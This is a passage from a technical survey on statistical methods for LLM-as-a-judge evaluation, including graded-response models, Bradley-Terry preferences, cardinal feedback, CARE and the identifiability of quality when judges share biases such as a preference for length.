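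For judges with good token probabilities, the probability-weighted average rating and the probability of "yes" matched or beat written 10-point ratings at ordering pairs, by up to 5 percentage points on average. On benchmarks that measure correlation with ratings from people or GPT-4, written ratings did about as well as the weighted averages, with correlations near 0.6 for the stronger judges. The probability of "yes" did clearly worse there because it is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

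Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, still treats them as equally spaced. The average can distinguish an 8.2 from a 7.7, but it can't correct a judge's leniency or show whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

### The graded-response model

The graded-response model, mentioned earlier as an alternative to the Gaussian one, estimates the size of the steps from the data. In this model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, each judge has a discrimination α and a threshold tₖ for every rating k above the lowest. If a response has latent quality θ, then

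P(rating is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − tₖ))

A response whose quality equals tₖ has an even chance of getting a rating of k or higher. The probability of a rating of exactly k is the probability of k or higher minus the probability of k + 1 or higher.

Suppose two judges use a 5-point scale and both have a discrimination of 2. The lenient judge's thresholds for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −3, −2, −1 and 0, and the severe judge's are −1, 0, 1 and 2.

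| Latent quality | Lenient judge's average rating | Severe judge's average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

The Gaussian model would correct for the lenient judge by subtracting a constant, but no single constant fits all three rows. In the graded-response model, the only difference between the judges is that one judge's thresholds are 2 units higher.

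The thresholds account for compression in a similar way. If a judge gives most responses an 8, its thresholds for 8 and 9 lie far apart. Under the model, an 8 from this judge is weak evidence, because the quality could be almost anywhere between those thresholds. A rare 6 is strong evidence that the response is poor.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, point out that a judge may use only 3, 4 and 5 on a 5-point scale. We then can't estimate the thresholds for 2 and 3 from its ratings, which makes its fitted parameters hard to compare with those of a judge that uses the whole scale. The units of the latent scale are also equal only if the logistic curve is equally steep at every threshold, which is itself an assumption.

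### The AI Security Institute's framework

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a related model to study judges, which it calls autograders. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, place each response on a latent scale at

position = average + grader effect + effect of the model that wrote the response

A set of thresholds, called cutpoints, then divides the latent scale into ratings. All graders share the same cutpoints, so the grader effect captures leniency, but the basic version can't represent one grader that compresses the scale and another that doesn't.

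This method can compare the models that wrote the responses and check the graders in one analysis. Researchers can add terms for response length or for a judge's tendency to favor its own model family. With many graders, they can treat people and LLMs as two groups and estimate how much individuals vary within each. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the method is Bayesian and returns a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when data are scarce.

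All the examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher who checks an LLM's grades against her own. In one example, the graders agree less often than chance would predict. Removing each grader's estimated effect raises agreement substantially, so most of the disagreement came from a difference in leniency rather than noise. An ordinary agreement statistic can't separate leniency from noise.

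In another example, which uses the researcher's 10-point rubric, the threshold for a 7 is 1.82 units above the threshold for a 6 on the latent scale, but the threshold for a 10 is only 0.62 units above the threshold for a 9. Because the data are simulated, this shows that the method can reveal unequal steps, not that LLM judges have them. A wide step in real data is also ambiguous, because it may mean that graders avoid certain numbers.

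The steps are so uneven that relabeling the ratings to match the latent distances could change which of two systems has the higher average, as in the earlier ordinal-scale example.

### Results with real judges

*AGORA* fits the graded-response model to a panel's ratings without human labels, then estimates each response's quality from all the judges' ratings together. A judge's influence on the estimate grows with the square of its discrimination. The fitting procedure pulls the discrimination of uninformative judges toward zero.

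Its main panel, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models, rated the SummEval summaries, the Topical-Chat replies and 19,725 translations. The table compares rank correlations with human ratings on the first two datasets. The middle row gives results for the model with fitted thresholds but the same discrimination for every judge.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 0.521 | 0.672 |
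| Graded-response model, equal discrimination | 0.533 | 0.672 |
| Full AGORA | 0.556 | 0.705 |

For translations the correlation rose only from 0.416 to 0.426. On the two datasets in the table, most of the gain came from giving better judges more influence. Allowing unequal steps added 0.012 on SummEval and nothing on Topical-Chat. It added somewhat more with random samples of 50 items, 0.014 and 0.016. Treating ratings as equally spaced therefore seems to do little harm when the goal is to rank responses, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the harm when the goal is to measure distances.

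Weighting judges by discrimination helps most when some of them are very bad. When *AGORA* added as many as eight judges that rated at random, the plain average's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while the weighted method's correlation stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. With a balanced panel of 14 judges, the weighted method's correlation was only slightly higher than the plain average's, at 0.577 against 0.572.

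The learned weights also tracked how well each judge agreed with people, with average rank correlations between 0.65 and 0.82 depending on the dataset, so they are a useful first screen for bad judges. But, as with BT-σ, judges that share a bias could get high weights by agreeing with one another.

Choi and colleagues use the graded-response model to diagnose each judge separately. They gave seven judges each evaluation prompt in four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The model assigns each item a single latent quality and each version of the prompt its own thresholds and discrimination. If the thresholds or discrimination change a lot between versions, the judge is sensitive to changes in the prompt that shouldn't matter.

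The first test is whether the spread of latent quality among items with the same rating stays similar across the four versions. The second is whether the reliability score, the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, is at least 0.7. No judge passed both tests on every criterion.

The number of points on the scale affected reliability. When the judges rated the naturalness of dialogue replies, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a 3-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a 5-point scale. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain, and reliability fell for some judges.

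A judge can be reliable without measuring what people care about. All the ratings were collected at temperature zero, so an error that a judge repeats in all four versions counts as quality. For generated and edited images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than for most of the text tasks, but the judges' ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings.

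## What can ratings show that preferences cannot?

Ratings record how good the judge considers each response and how far apart two responses are, while a binary preference records neither. The distances are unreliable, though, because judges favor certain numbers and can't score above the top of the scale.

### Absolute level

Suppose a judge rates three answers to a medical question 8, 6 and 5. The developer then updates the system, and the same judge rates the three new answers 5, 3 and 2. The preferences within each set are the same, because every rating fell by 3 points. The Bradley-Terry scores are also the same, since they depend only on differences. Only the ratings show that the answers got worse. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data contain only relative information.

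Comparing the new answers with the old ones would also reveal the decline, but it wouldn't show whether the old answers were acceptable. For that, we need an anchor of known level, such as an answer that examiners placed exactly on the pass mark. An answer that beats the anchor then passes, but the information about absolute level comes from the examiners rather than the comparison.

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) concludes that pairwise comparison, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams, but it doesn't rule out comparison in principle. In one study it reviews, a pairwise judge given the grading rubric matched ordinary rubric grading on US exams. The paper says that anchored comparisons with a reason for each criterion are still untested.

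Ratings contain information about the level of quality, but on the judge's own scale. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that average ratings on MT-Bench differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the judge. We therefore can't assume that a 7 means "acceptable", but a drop in one judge's ratings is still informative if the judge and its prompt stay the same.

### Gains and losses on different prompts

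Suppose a judge rates the answers of systems A and B to ten prompts. A scores 1 point higher than B on six prompts and 3 points lower on the other four.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 6/10 | 60% | A |
| A's average rating minus B's | (6 × 1 − 4 × 3)/10 | −0.6 | B |

The win rate is the right summary if we want to know how often A gives the better answer. A user who picks the better of the two answers to a random prompt will pick A's 60% of the time. The average is the right summary if large losses should outweigh small gains, as they do for a company that must choose one system for all its customers and is harmed by bad answers. But the average, unlike the win rate, is only meaningful if a point is worth the same on every prompt.

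Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue formally for the win rate in *Preference learning made easy*. They require a system's score to rise with the probability that its response is preferred, and to weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that only the win rate and its variants, which average some increasing function of the preference probability, meet both requirements. An average of latent quality scores meets them only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also notes that we can estimate a win rate from preferences without assuming that model.

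The proof doesn't determine which increasing function to use, and the choice affects how much strong preferences count. In the ordinary win rate, a 99% preference counts about 5 times as much as a 60% preference, measured from an even split. If we average the log-odds instead, it counts about 11 times as much.

A win rate also depends on the opponents. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives the example of two models that score 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8 on three tests. The second model wins two of the three head-to-head comparisons. If we add a weaker model that scores 9 on every test, the first two models tie, with an average win rate of two thirds each. A second copy of the weak model would put the first model ahead. The average scores of the two original models stay at 10 and 10.7 throughout.

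The judge's noise also affects the win rate. In the ten-prompt example, suppose a noisy judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and prefers a response that is 1 point better 60% of the time. It then prefers a response that is 3 points better 77% of the time. A's expected win rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 23% = 45%, so B is now ahead. Noise reverses the judge's preference more often when the gap is small, so the win rate partly reflects the size of the gaps.

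### The size of a single gap

The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on which response won each comparison, so the model can estimate the size of the gap in quality between two responses only from reversals, where the judge prefers A on one occasion and B on another. If a judge always ranks five responses in the same order, its preferences are the same whether the responses are evenly spaced in quality or four are excellent and one is terrible.

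Whether a judge's preference reverses when two options swap places does give information about the gap between them. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, showing each pair in both orders. Earlier comparisons by teachers provided reference scores. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, the judge's confidence was also higher on comparisons that were clearer to people. Two human labelers agreed on 55% of the comparisons that the judge found hardest and 82% of those where its confidence was highest.

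But the frequency of reversals also depends on the judge. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders for only 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the most distant ones. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 72% and 90%. Still, the two judges' rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Brocai and Becker explain that reversals on close pairs are expected under the Bradley-Terry model, but errors on distant pairs compress the whole scale.

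Ayyagari found similarly large differences between judges when rerunning identical comparisons at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the systems it compared. If these were reversal rates for a single pair, the Bradley-Terry gap would be 6.6 at the lowest rate and 2.2 at the highest.

The sampling temperature also changes the inferred gap. When a judge writes only "A" or "B", the software divides the log-odds of the two tokens by the temperature before drawing one. A judge that picks A 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 would therefore pick it about 84% of the time at 0.5, and the inferred gap in log-odds would double.

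| Temperature | A's win share | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.69 |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 4.24 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

Lowering the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same, and they can still be measured as long as reversals are frequent enough to be counted. But gaps that different developers measured at different temperatures are not comparable. If the judge reasons before its verdict, the scaling is no longer exact, because the temperature also affects the reasoning.

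In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the average share of verdicts that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), temperature made almost no difference. On the harder of its two test sets, a small Qwen3 judge had an instability score of 0.379 at both temperature 0.1 and 0.9. That study tests judges by swapping the order of the answers, so much of the instability is probably order bias, which a lower temperature doesn't remove.

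The output format also affects how often a judge reverses its verdict. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, repeating each setup at temperature zero. The winner reversed between runs on 2.0% of prompts when the judge reasoned first, under the benchmark's default instructions, and on 0.4% or fewer when it gave only a verdict.

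Ratings avoid this problem in principle. Under the Gaussian rating model, more noise makes the average margin less precise but doesn't change its expected size. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test in which a judge rated each of 30 responses five times at each temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical spread of repeated ratings from 0.07 to 1.01 points, but the rank correlation between the average rating and the true level stayed near 0.88. The averages therefore still ranked the responses about as accurately, but rank correlation doesn't measure whether the distances between them were preserved.

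Qian and colleagues tested one way to put preferences from different judges on a common scale. Before fitting the Bradley-Terry model, they rescaled each judge's probabilities to match human judgments, which requires human labels.

### The argument for cardinal feedback

Binary preferences are ordinal data, because they record only order. Cardinal data also record how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only ordinal feedback can always select the model that a developer would most prefer. The proof needs only two prompts:

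1. Two models differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second.
2. Two developers agree on which answers are better. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers give identical labels, so a training method selects the same model for both. For one of them, it is the wrong model.

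More preference labels don't help, because the two developers would agree on all of them. One objection is that real preferences are noisy, so the Bradley-Terry model can recover their strength from how often they reverse. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the frequency of reversals doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical information to dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, but this point is weaker because a model can learn about reversals by pooling similar pairs.

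Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such amounts for pairs of chatbot responses. The payments were hypothetical, and some labelers compared each improvement with a reference improvement instead of valuing it in money. The labelers reported that stating an amount took only 6 to 10% longer than stating a preference.

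Whitfill and Slocum ran the most direct test, using pairs of models that differed on three prompts so that labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training on binary preferences, with a cardinal version that uses the stated amounts. Across 401 cases, DPO favored the labeler's preferred model 83.3% of the time, and the cardinal version did so 90.3% of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, DPO was correct 33.3% of the time and the cardinal version 91.7%. (These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent.) Binary preferences were therefore usually enough, at least with so few prompts.

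In a simulation, the cardinal method achieved 50% higher average quality than DPO. But an existing scoring model supplied both the labels and the final measure of quality, so the cardinal labels had no human error.

The results were less clear when Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real labels. On new pairs, the cardinal method favored the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. When they weighted each pair by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The cardinal method did better on differences in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on differences in style (55.6% against 66.7%). The paper gives no error bars for these figures.

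The theorem also applies to ordinal labels from an LLM judge, because it depends only on what the labels contain. But all the cardinal labels used for training on real data came from people, so the experiments don't show that an LLM judge can give useful amounts. The labelers also saw both responses together, so their amounts are not differences between separate ratings. Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary rating scales are unsuitable for their purpose, because a 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a 1.

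### Is a point worth the same everywhere?

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two sets of scores must share a common unit across prompts to rank all models the same way, but they don't need a common zero. If a judge rates every poem 2 points too high, the difference between two models' scores doesn't change. If the judge spreads its ratings of math answers twice as widely as its ratings of poems, math counts twice as much in the average.

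In the ten-prompt example, B's higher average rating may not mean higher average quality, because a point may be worth more on some prompts than on others. If a point on the four prompts that B wins is worth less than half as much as a point on the other six, A has the higher average quality. The uneven steps found in real ratings make such distortions plausible.

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. Those differences cancel when two systems answer the same prompts, so comparing systems depends on the differences between answers to the same prompt, which GPT-5's ratings tracked only weakly. This is a reason to be cautious about the size of any single margin, though it doesn't directly test whether the unit is constant.

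Comparing numbers from different people raises the same problem. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which assumes that all labelers saw equally important differences on average. Labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small separate set of responses.

These problems lead some researchers to prefer comparisons even when they want numeric scores. Frauen and colleagues say preferences are often simpler and more reliable to collect than absolute scores. *From Weights to Words* argues that comparisons are less affected by drift in how a judge uses a scale, because each comparison is local. Brocai and Becker note that asking people how close two texts are in quality assumes people can judge this reliably.

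Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's, and both imply that we can't learn from binary preferences alone how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Zhang and Ranganath respond by using the win rate, and Whitfill and Slocum by collecting different data. The better choice depends on whether the prompts differ in importance by more than the error in measuring it. If one prompt concerns a drug dose and another the wording of a birthday card, even a crude measure of importance is probably better than counting both equally. If all the prompts are similarly important, a noisy measure may be worse than counting them equally.

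### Graded preferences and side-by-side ratings

A graded preference records roughly how much better one response is. Zhao and colleagues' prompt has six options, from A being "far superior" to B being "far superior", and doesn't allow ties. Arena-Hard has five options, including a tie. It counts a slight preference as one win, a strong preference as three, and a tie as half a win.

The weights are a convention, but they can change which model wins. In the ten-prompt example, suppose the judge reports each 1-point gap as a slight preference and each 3-point gap as a strong one. With Arena-Hard's weights, A gets 6 weighted wins and B gets 12. A would be ahead if a strong preference counted for less than 1.5 slight ones. Yorke scored one set of verdicts with both Arena-Hard's weights and equally spaced grades and reached the same conclusions, but the two models in that test were almost evenly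 matched.

Yorke also gives some evidence that grades contain information about the size of a gap. The study coded the five grades from −2 to 2, averaged them over both answer orders, and used the absolute value of the average as the margin. It then measured how often the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed between two other runs of the same setup.

| Margin | Prompts whose outcome changed |
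|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Strong preferences were much more repeatable than slight ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a small change can reverse a verdict that is close to a tie. The data also come from a single judge and include no reference labels, so they don't show that the strong preferences reflected large differences in quality.

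Grades can shift with the instructions, just as ratings can. When Yorke removed several of the usual instructions and had the judge give only a verdict, without reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. A response judged "slightly better" in one setup may therefore tie in another.

A judge can also rate both responses in a single call. Under the comparison prompt in *From Weights to Words*, the judge states how much of a quality each option has, then which has more and by how much. Seeing both responses could help the judge notice small differences, and leniency still cancels out of the margin between the ratings. The closest evidence that such margins are useful comes from Whitfill and Slocum's human labelers, who also saw both responses before stating an amount.

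However, rating two answers side by side may distort their absolute ratings, because a mediocre answer can look good next to a terrible one. A developer can check for this by having the judge rate the same answer beside several others of different quality. If the rating depends on the other answer, the developer can't compare ratings from different pairs as if the judge had rated each answer alone.

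## What can neither format recover without reference labels?

Reference labels cost money, so developers often check a judge against other judges instead. Judges that agree are probably responding to the same thing, but their agreement can't show that this thing is quality, whether they give ratings or preferences.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely under the model. More data reduce random error, but they can't recover a quantity that isn't identifiable.

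### What agreement can prove

Suppose three judges rate many responses and the Gaussian rating model holds, with independent noise. We choose the unit of latent quality so that its standard deviation is 1. The covariance between two judges' ratings is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. Independent noise contributes nothing to it, so it equals the product of the two judges' discriminations. Suppose the three covariances are

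a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.40, a₂a₃ = 0.30

Then a₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8, which gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.5. This recovers each judge's discrimination without labels. Two judges would not be enough, because a covariance of 0.48 could come from discriminations of 0.8 and 0.6 or of 0.96 and 0.5.

Now suppose the judges ignore quality and reward length. If an extra standard deviation of length raises their ratings by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 points, the covariances are again 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The calculation gives the same answers, but the "quality" it estimates for each response is the response's length.

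The shared factor could also be a mixture of quality and length. If the two are uncorrelated and all three judges respond to 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × length, the covariances are the same. The ratings are compatible with a shared factor whose correlation with quality is 1, 0.6 or 0. They are also compatible with all three judges rating worse responses higher, because discriminations of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 have the same pairwise products as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

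### Several factors and the rotation problem

Judges usually respond to more than one property of a response. In the table below, quality and length are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each number is how many points a one-standard-deviation increase in that factor adds to a judge's rating. The last two columns describe the same judges in terms of two mixtures of quality and length, F = 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × length and G = 0.8 × length − 0.6 × quality.

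| Judge | Quality | Length | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both descriptions imply the same covariances. For judges 1 and 2, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.75 using quality and length, and 1.0 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 using F and G. If we plot each judge as a point, with its responses to the two factors as coordinates, switching from quality and length to F and G rotates the axes without moving the points. Any other rotation would fit the covariances equally well, however many judges we add.

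Normal ratings offer no further evidence, because means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution. The two descriptions predict exactly the same ratings.

### How third moments help

Ratings that aren't normally distributed contain more information. Suppose one response in five is excellent and the rest are equally mediocre, while length is still normally distributed. Quality is then skewed, and when its standard deviation is 1, its third moment (the average cube of its deviation from the mean) is 1.5, compared with zero for a normal distribution.

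We can use this skew to separate quality from length. For each response, we square judge 1's deviation from its average rating and multiply by judge 2's deviation, then average over all responses. The effects of length and noise average out, leaving 1.5 × 0.5² × 1.1 = 0.41. If we square judge 2's deviation instead, we get 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.1² = 0.91. The ratio is 0.45, which is 0.5/1.1, the ratio of judge 1's sensitivity to quality to judge 2's. If F were the skewed factor and G an independent normal one, these two third moments would be equal. They differ, so we can rule that description out.

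But third moments don't tell us what the factors are. If length were skewed and quality normal, the same calculation would isolate length.

### How CARE separates quality from confounders

CARE, Zhao and colleagues' method for panels with shared errors, has one version for normally distributed ratings and another that uses third moments. Both start with the inverse of the ratings' covariance matrix. An entry near zero in the inverse means two judges' ratings are unrelated once we account for the other judges. CARE splits the inverse into a sparse part, which captures direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, which captures hidden factors that influence many judges.

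The Gaussian version takes the main directions of the low-rank part as the factors. To determine the rotation, it assumes the hidden factors are independent and differ in strength, and the judges' links to different factors are orthogonal, meaning their products sum to zero across the panel. Orthogonality holds, for example, if each judge responds to only one factor. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors.

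Large departures can make the method find the wrong factors. In the table above, multiplying the quality and length entries in each row and adding the results gives 1.2, while doing the same for F and G gives zero. The Gaussian version would therefore find F and G if it were given a larger panel with equal numbers of these three kinds of judge, all equally noisy. It would then treat F, the stronger factor, as quality, even though F has a correlation of 0.6 with length.

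The mixture version assumes that each response is either good or bad and either has or lacks one confounding trait, such as excessive length. This makes four kinds of response. The method works in four steps:

1. Use the sparse part to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them.
2. Average the products of three ratings, one from each group.
3. Decompose these averages to find how common each kind of response is and what average rating each judge gives it.
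4. Use Bayes' rule to turn each response's ratings into a probability that it is good.

This requires the three groups' ratings to be independent among responses of the same kind, and the four kinds to receive sufficiently different ratings. In a simulation with 12 judges, grouping them by their detected links cut the error to less than a tenth of what random groups gave.

Both versions still need a way to identify which factor is quality. By default, the Gaussian version assumes it is the strongest one. The mixture version uses the same direction to determine which two kinds of response are good. A small set of human ratings can replace this assumption in either version.

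Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The Gaussian version had the lowest average error on each of six datasets with numeric labels. Overall, its error was 17% lower than that of the plain average of the ratings. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, is relative to a majority vote on one dataset. Relative to the plain average on that dataset, the reduction is 9%.

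On five of six classification and preference datasets, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method. But on SHP, a set of human preferences, the mixture version was right 69.5% of the time and the Gaussian version 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for the plain average. A developer without labels would not know which version to use. The researchers also chose CARE's settings by their performance on a validation set containing 15% of the data, so these results don't show how well it works without any labels.

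The assumption that the strongest factor is quality held on the six datasets with numeric labels. The strongest factor gave the lowest error on every dataset, though two had no other usable factor. In a simulation where most of the ratings depended only on the confounder, the Gaussian version's accuracy fell toward chance as the confounder grew stronger. The mixture version stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct groups and used a small validation set to identify quality.

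CARE reduces shared biases but does not reliably remove them. When the researchers added a fake citation to responses, the plain average of the ratings changed by 0.33 points on a 10-point scale and CARE's score by 0.23. They also tested wrong answers built around empty phrases such as "Thought process:". A majority of judges accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the phrase. The mixture version accepted none for two of the six phrases, but 37% to 50% for the other four.

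### When reference labels share the judges' bias

If the people who write reference labels also favor long answers, comparing judges with those labels will make the judges look more accurate than they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks when we can measure this overlap. (An anchor here is a set of reference labels.) The model is

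judge's rating = quality + shared error + noise

reference label = quality + λ × shared error + noise

where λ is zero for a clean set of labels. Two judges and two sets of labels, X and Y, are enough to identify the overlap. Let K be the covariance between the judges, P the covariance between the two sets of labels, and M(X) and M(Y) the covariances between the judges and each set. Then

variance of quality = (K × P − M(X) × M(Y)) / (K + P − M(X) − M(Y))

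For example, suppose quality and the shared error both have a variance of 1, and λ is 0.5 for X and 0.2 for Y. Then K = 2, P = 1.1, M(X) = 1.5 and M(Y) = 1.2, and the formula gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, the variance of quality. Subtracting this from K gives 1, the variance of the shared error, and subtracting it from M(X) and M(Y) gives 0.5 and 0.2, the values of λ.

This avoids having to trust either set. In a simulation, the errors in the two sets of labels had correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 with the judges' shared error. A method that wrongly treated the second set as clean estimated the first set's correlation as −0.002 instead of 0.5.

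The formula has two limits. If an error affects the judges and the labels equally, the model counts it as quality, because nothing in the data separates the two. The formula also requires all judges to have the same discrimination. Sunkavalli checked this assumption on two real panels, one of three human raters and one of six LLM judges, and both failed. The LLM judges' discriminations ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. When Sunkavalli constructed labels for the LLM panel with error correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the method estimated them as 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03.

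The formula needs covariances on a common scale, where one point means the same for the judges and the labels. If all scores are ordinal, no such scale exists, so we can estimate only correlations. Sunkavalli shows that correlations alone do not identify the overlap, and gives an example in which the same correlations fit an overlap of either 0.30 or 0.80.

The rotation problem also arises when each set of ordinal labels can have its own scale. On a common continuous scale, the model assumes that every judge and every set of labels responds equally to quality, which fixes the direction of the quality axis. Separate scales remove that constraint, so the axes can rotate. Another set of ordinal labels provides new correlations but also adds another unknown scale, so the new set can rotate along with the rest.

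The overlap becomes identifiable again if the judges give ordinal ratings but there are at least three sets of continuous labels. In a simulation with six judges on a 5-point scale and 4,000 responses, the estimates averaged 0.28, 0.67 and 0.48 for true overlaps of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs. Estimates from small samples are less reliable. With three judges and 431 responses, using errors from real human raters, the average estimate for a clean set of labels was 0.37.

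### Ranking systems when the judge's errors are unknown

Ranking systems takes less information than measuring the quality of each response. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, studied when the ranking is identifiable from how often a judge gives each score. They represent judges and systems as points in a simplex, a line segment for two possible scores and a triangle for three. Each corner stands for always receiving one particular score.

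A single pass/fail judge is enough to rank systems by their share of good answers if it has the same error rates on every system and does better than chance. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A system's pass rate is then 30% plus 0.6 times its share of good answers, so a system with 50% good answers has a pass rate of 60%, and one with 70% has a pass rate of 72%. Because more good answers always mean a higher pass rate, we can rank the systems without knowing the 90% or the 30%, but we need both numbers to convert a pass rate into the true share of good answers.

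A judge may treat its own answers differently, but Vossler and colleagues show that two judges and four systems are then enough to recover the ranking. Suppose models A and B are both judges and competitors, while C and D only compete, and we ignore each judge's verdicts on its own answers. Judge A passes 60% of C's answers, 66% of B's and 72% of D's, so B lies halfway between C and D. Judge B, which has different error rates, passes 40% of C's answers, 60% of D's and 70% of A's, so A's lead over C is 1.5 times D's. The true order, from best to worst, is therefore A, D, B, C.

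With three or more scores, the ranking is no longer identifiable in general, even if the judge makes the same errors on every system. In this example, both systems have an average rating of 2:

| System | Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 | True average if the judge gives a fifth of true 3s a 2 | True average if the judge gives a fifth of true 1s a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10%, 80%, 10% | 2.025 | 1.975 |
| Y | 40%, 20%, 40% | 2.100 | 1.900 |

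Y is better if the judge underrates some excellent answers, and X is better if the judge overrates some poor ones. More ratings of the same kind can't show which case holds. The result allows for any number of judges, but it uses only how often each judge gives each score, not which responses several judges rate alike. Methods such as CARE's mixture version use that information, but they require stronger assumptions about independence.

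Many rankings are clear even without reference labels. A system that gets mostly 3s is almost certainly better than one that gets mostly 1s. Vossler and colleagues re-ranked systems on five benchmarks, allowing the judge's errors to differ between systems. On three benchmarks, the new rankings correlated with the original ones above 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Answers on MMLU-Pro are either right or wrong, so using only two scores doesn't guarantee a stable ranking if the judge's errors vary between systems.

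Ordinary error bars leave out uncertainty about the judge's errors. On MMLU-Pro, 95% bootstrap intervals for the systems' ranks contained the true rank only 47% of the time. The paper's Bayesian method, which also accounts for this uncertainty, produced wider intervals that always contained the true rank. On Omni-MATH, the bootstrap intervals contained it 37% of the time and the Bayesian intervals 74%.

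### Which biases cancel in a comparison

Constant leniency cancels out of a margin, but a bias toward longer responses does not. Suppose a judge's rating is the response's quality plus half a point for every 100 words. Response A has a quality of 7 and 200 words, and response B has a quality of 6 and 500 words. The judge gives A an 8 and B an 8.5, so it prefers the worse response.

| Bias | Does it cancel in a comparison? |
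|---|---|
| Constant leniency | Yes |
| Extra leniency on some prompts | Yes, if both responses answer the same prompt |
| Preference for the response shown first | Largely, if the judge sees both orders |
| Taste for length or style | Only if the responses are equally long or similar in style |
| Favoring its own model family | Only if both responses come from that family or neither does |

A panel of judges that share the preference for length could choose B unanimously, in both presentation orders and without cycles. The Bradley-Terry model would fit these choices well and give B the higher score.

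A developer who suspects a length bias can limit comparisons to responses of similar length, which needs no labels. This works only for biases that someone has thought of. It can also remove real differences in quality, because some responses are longer for good reason.

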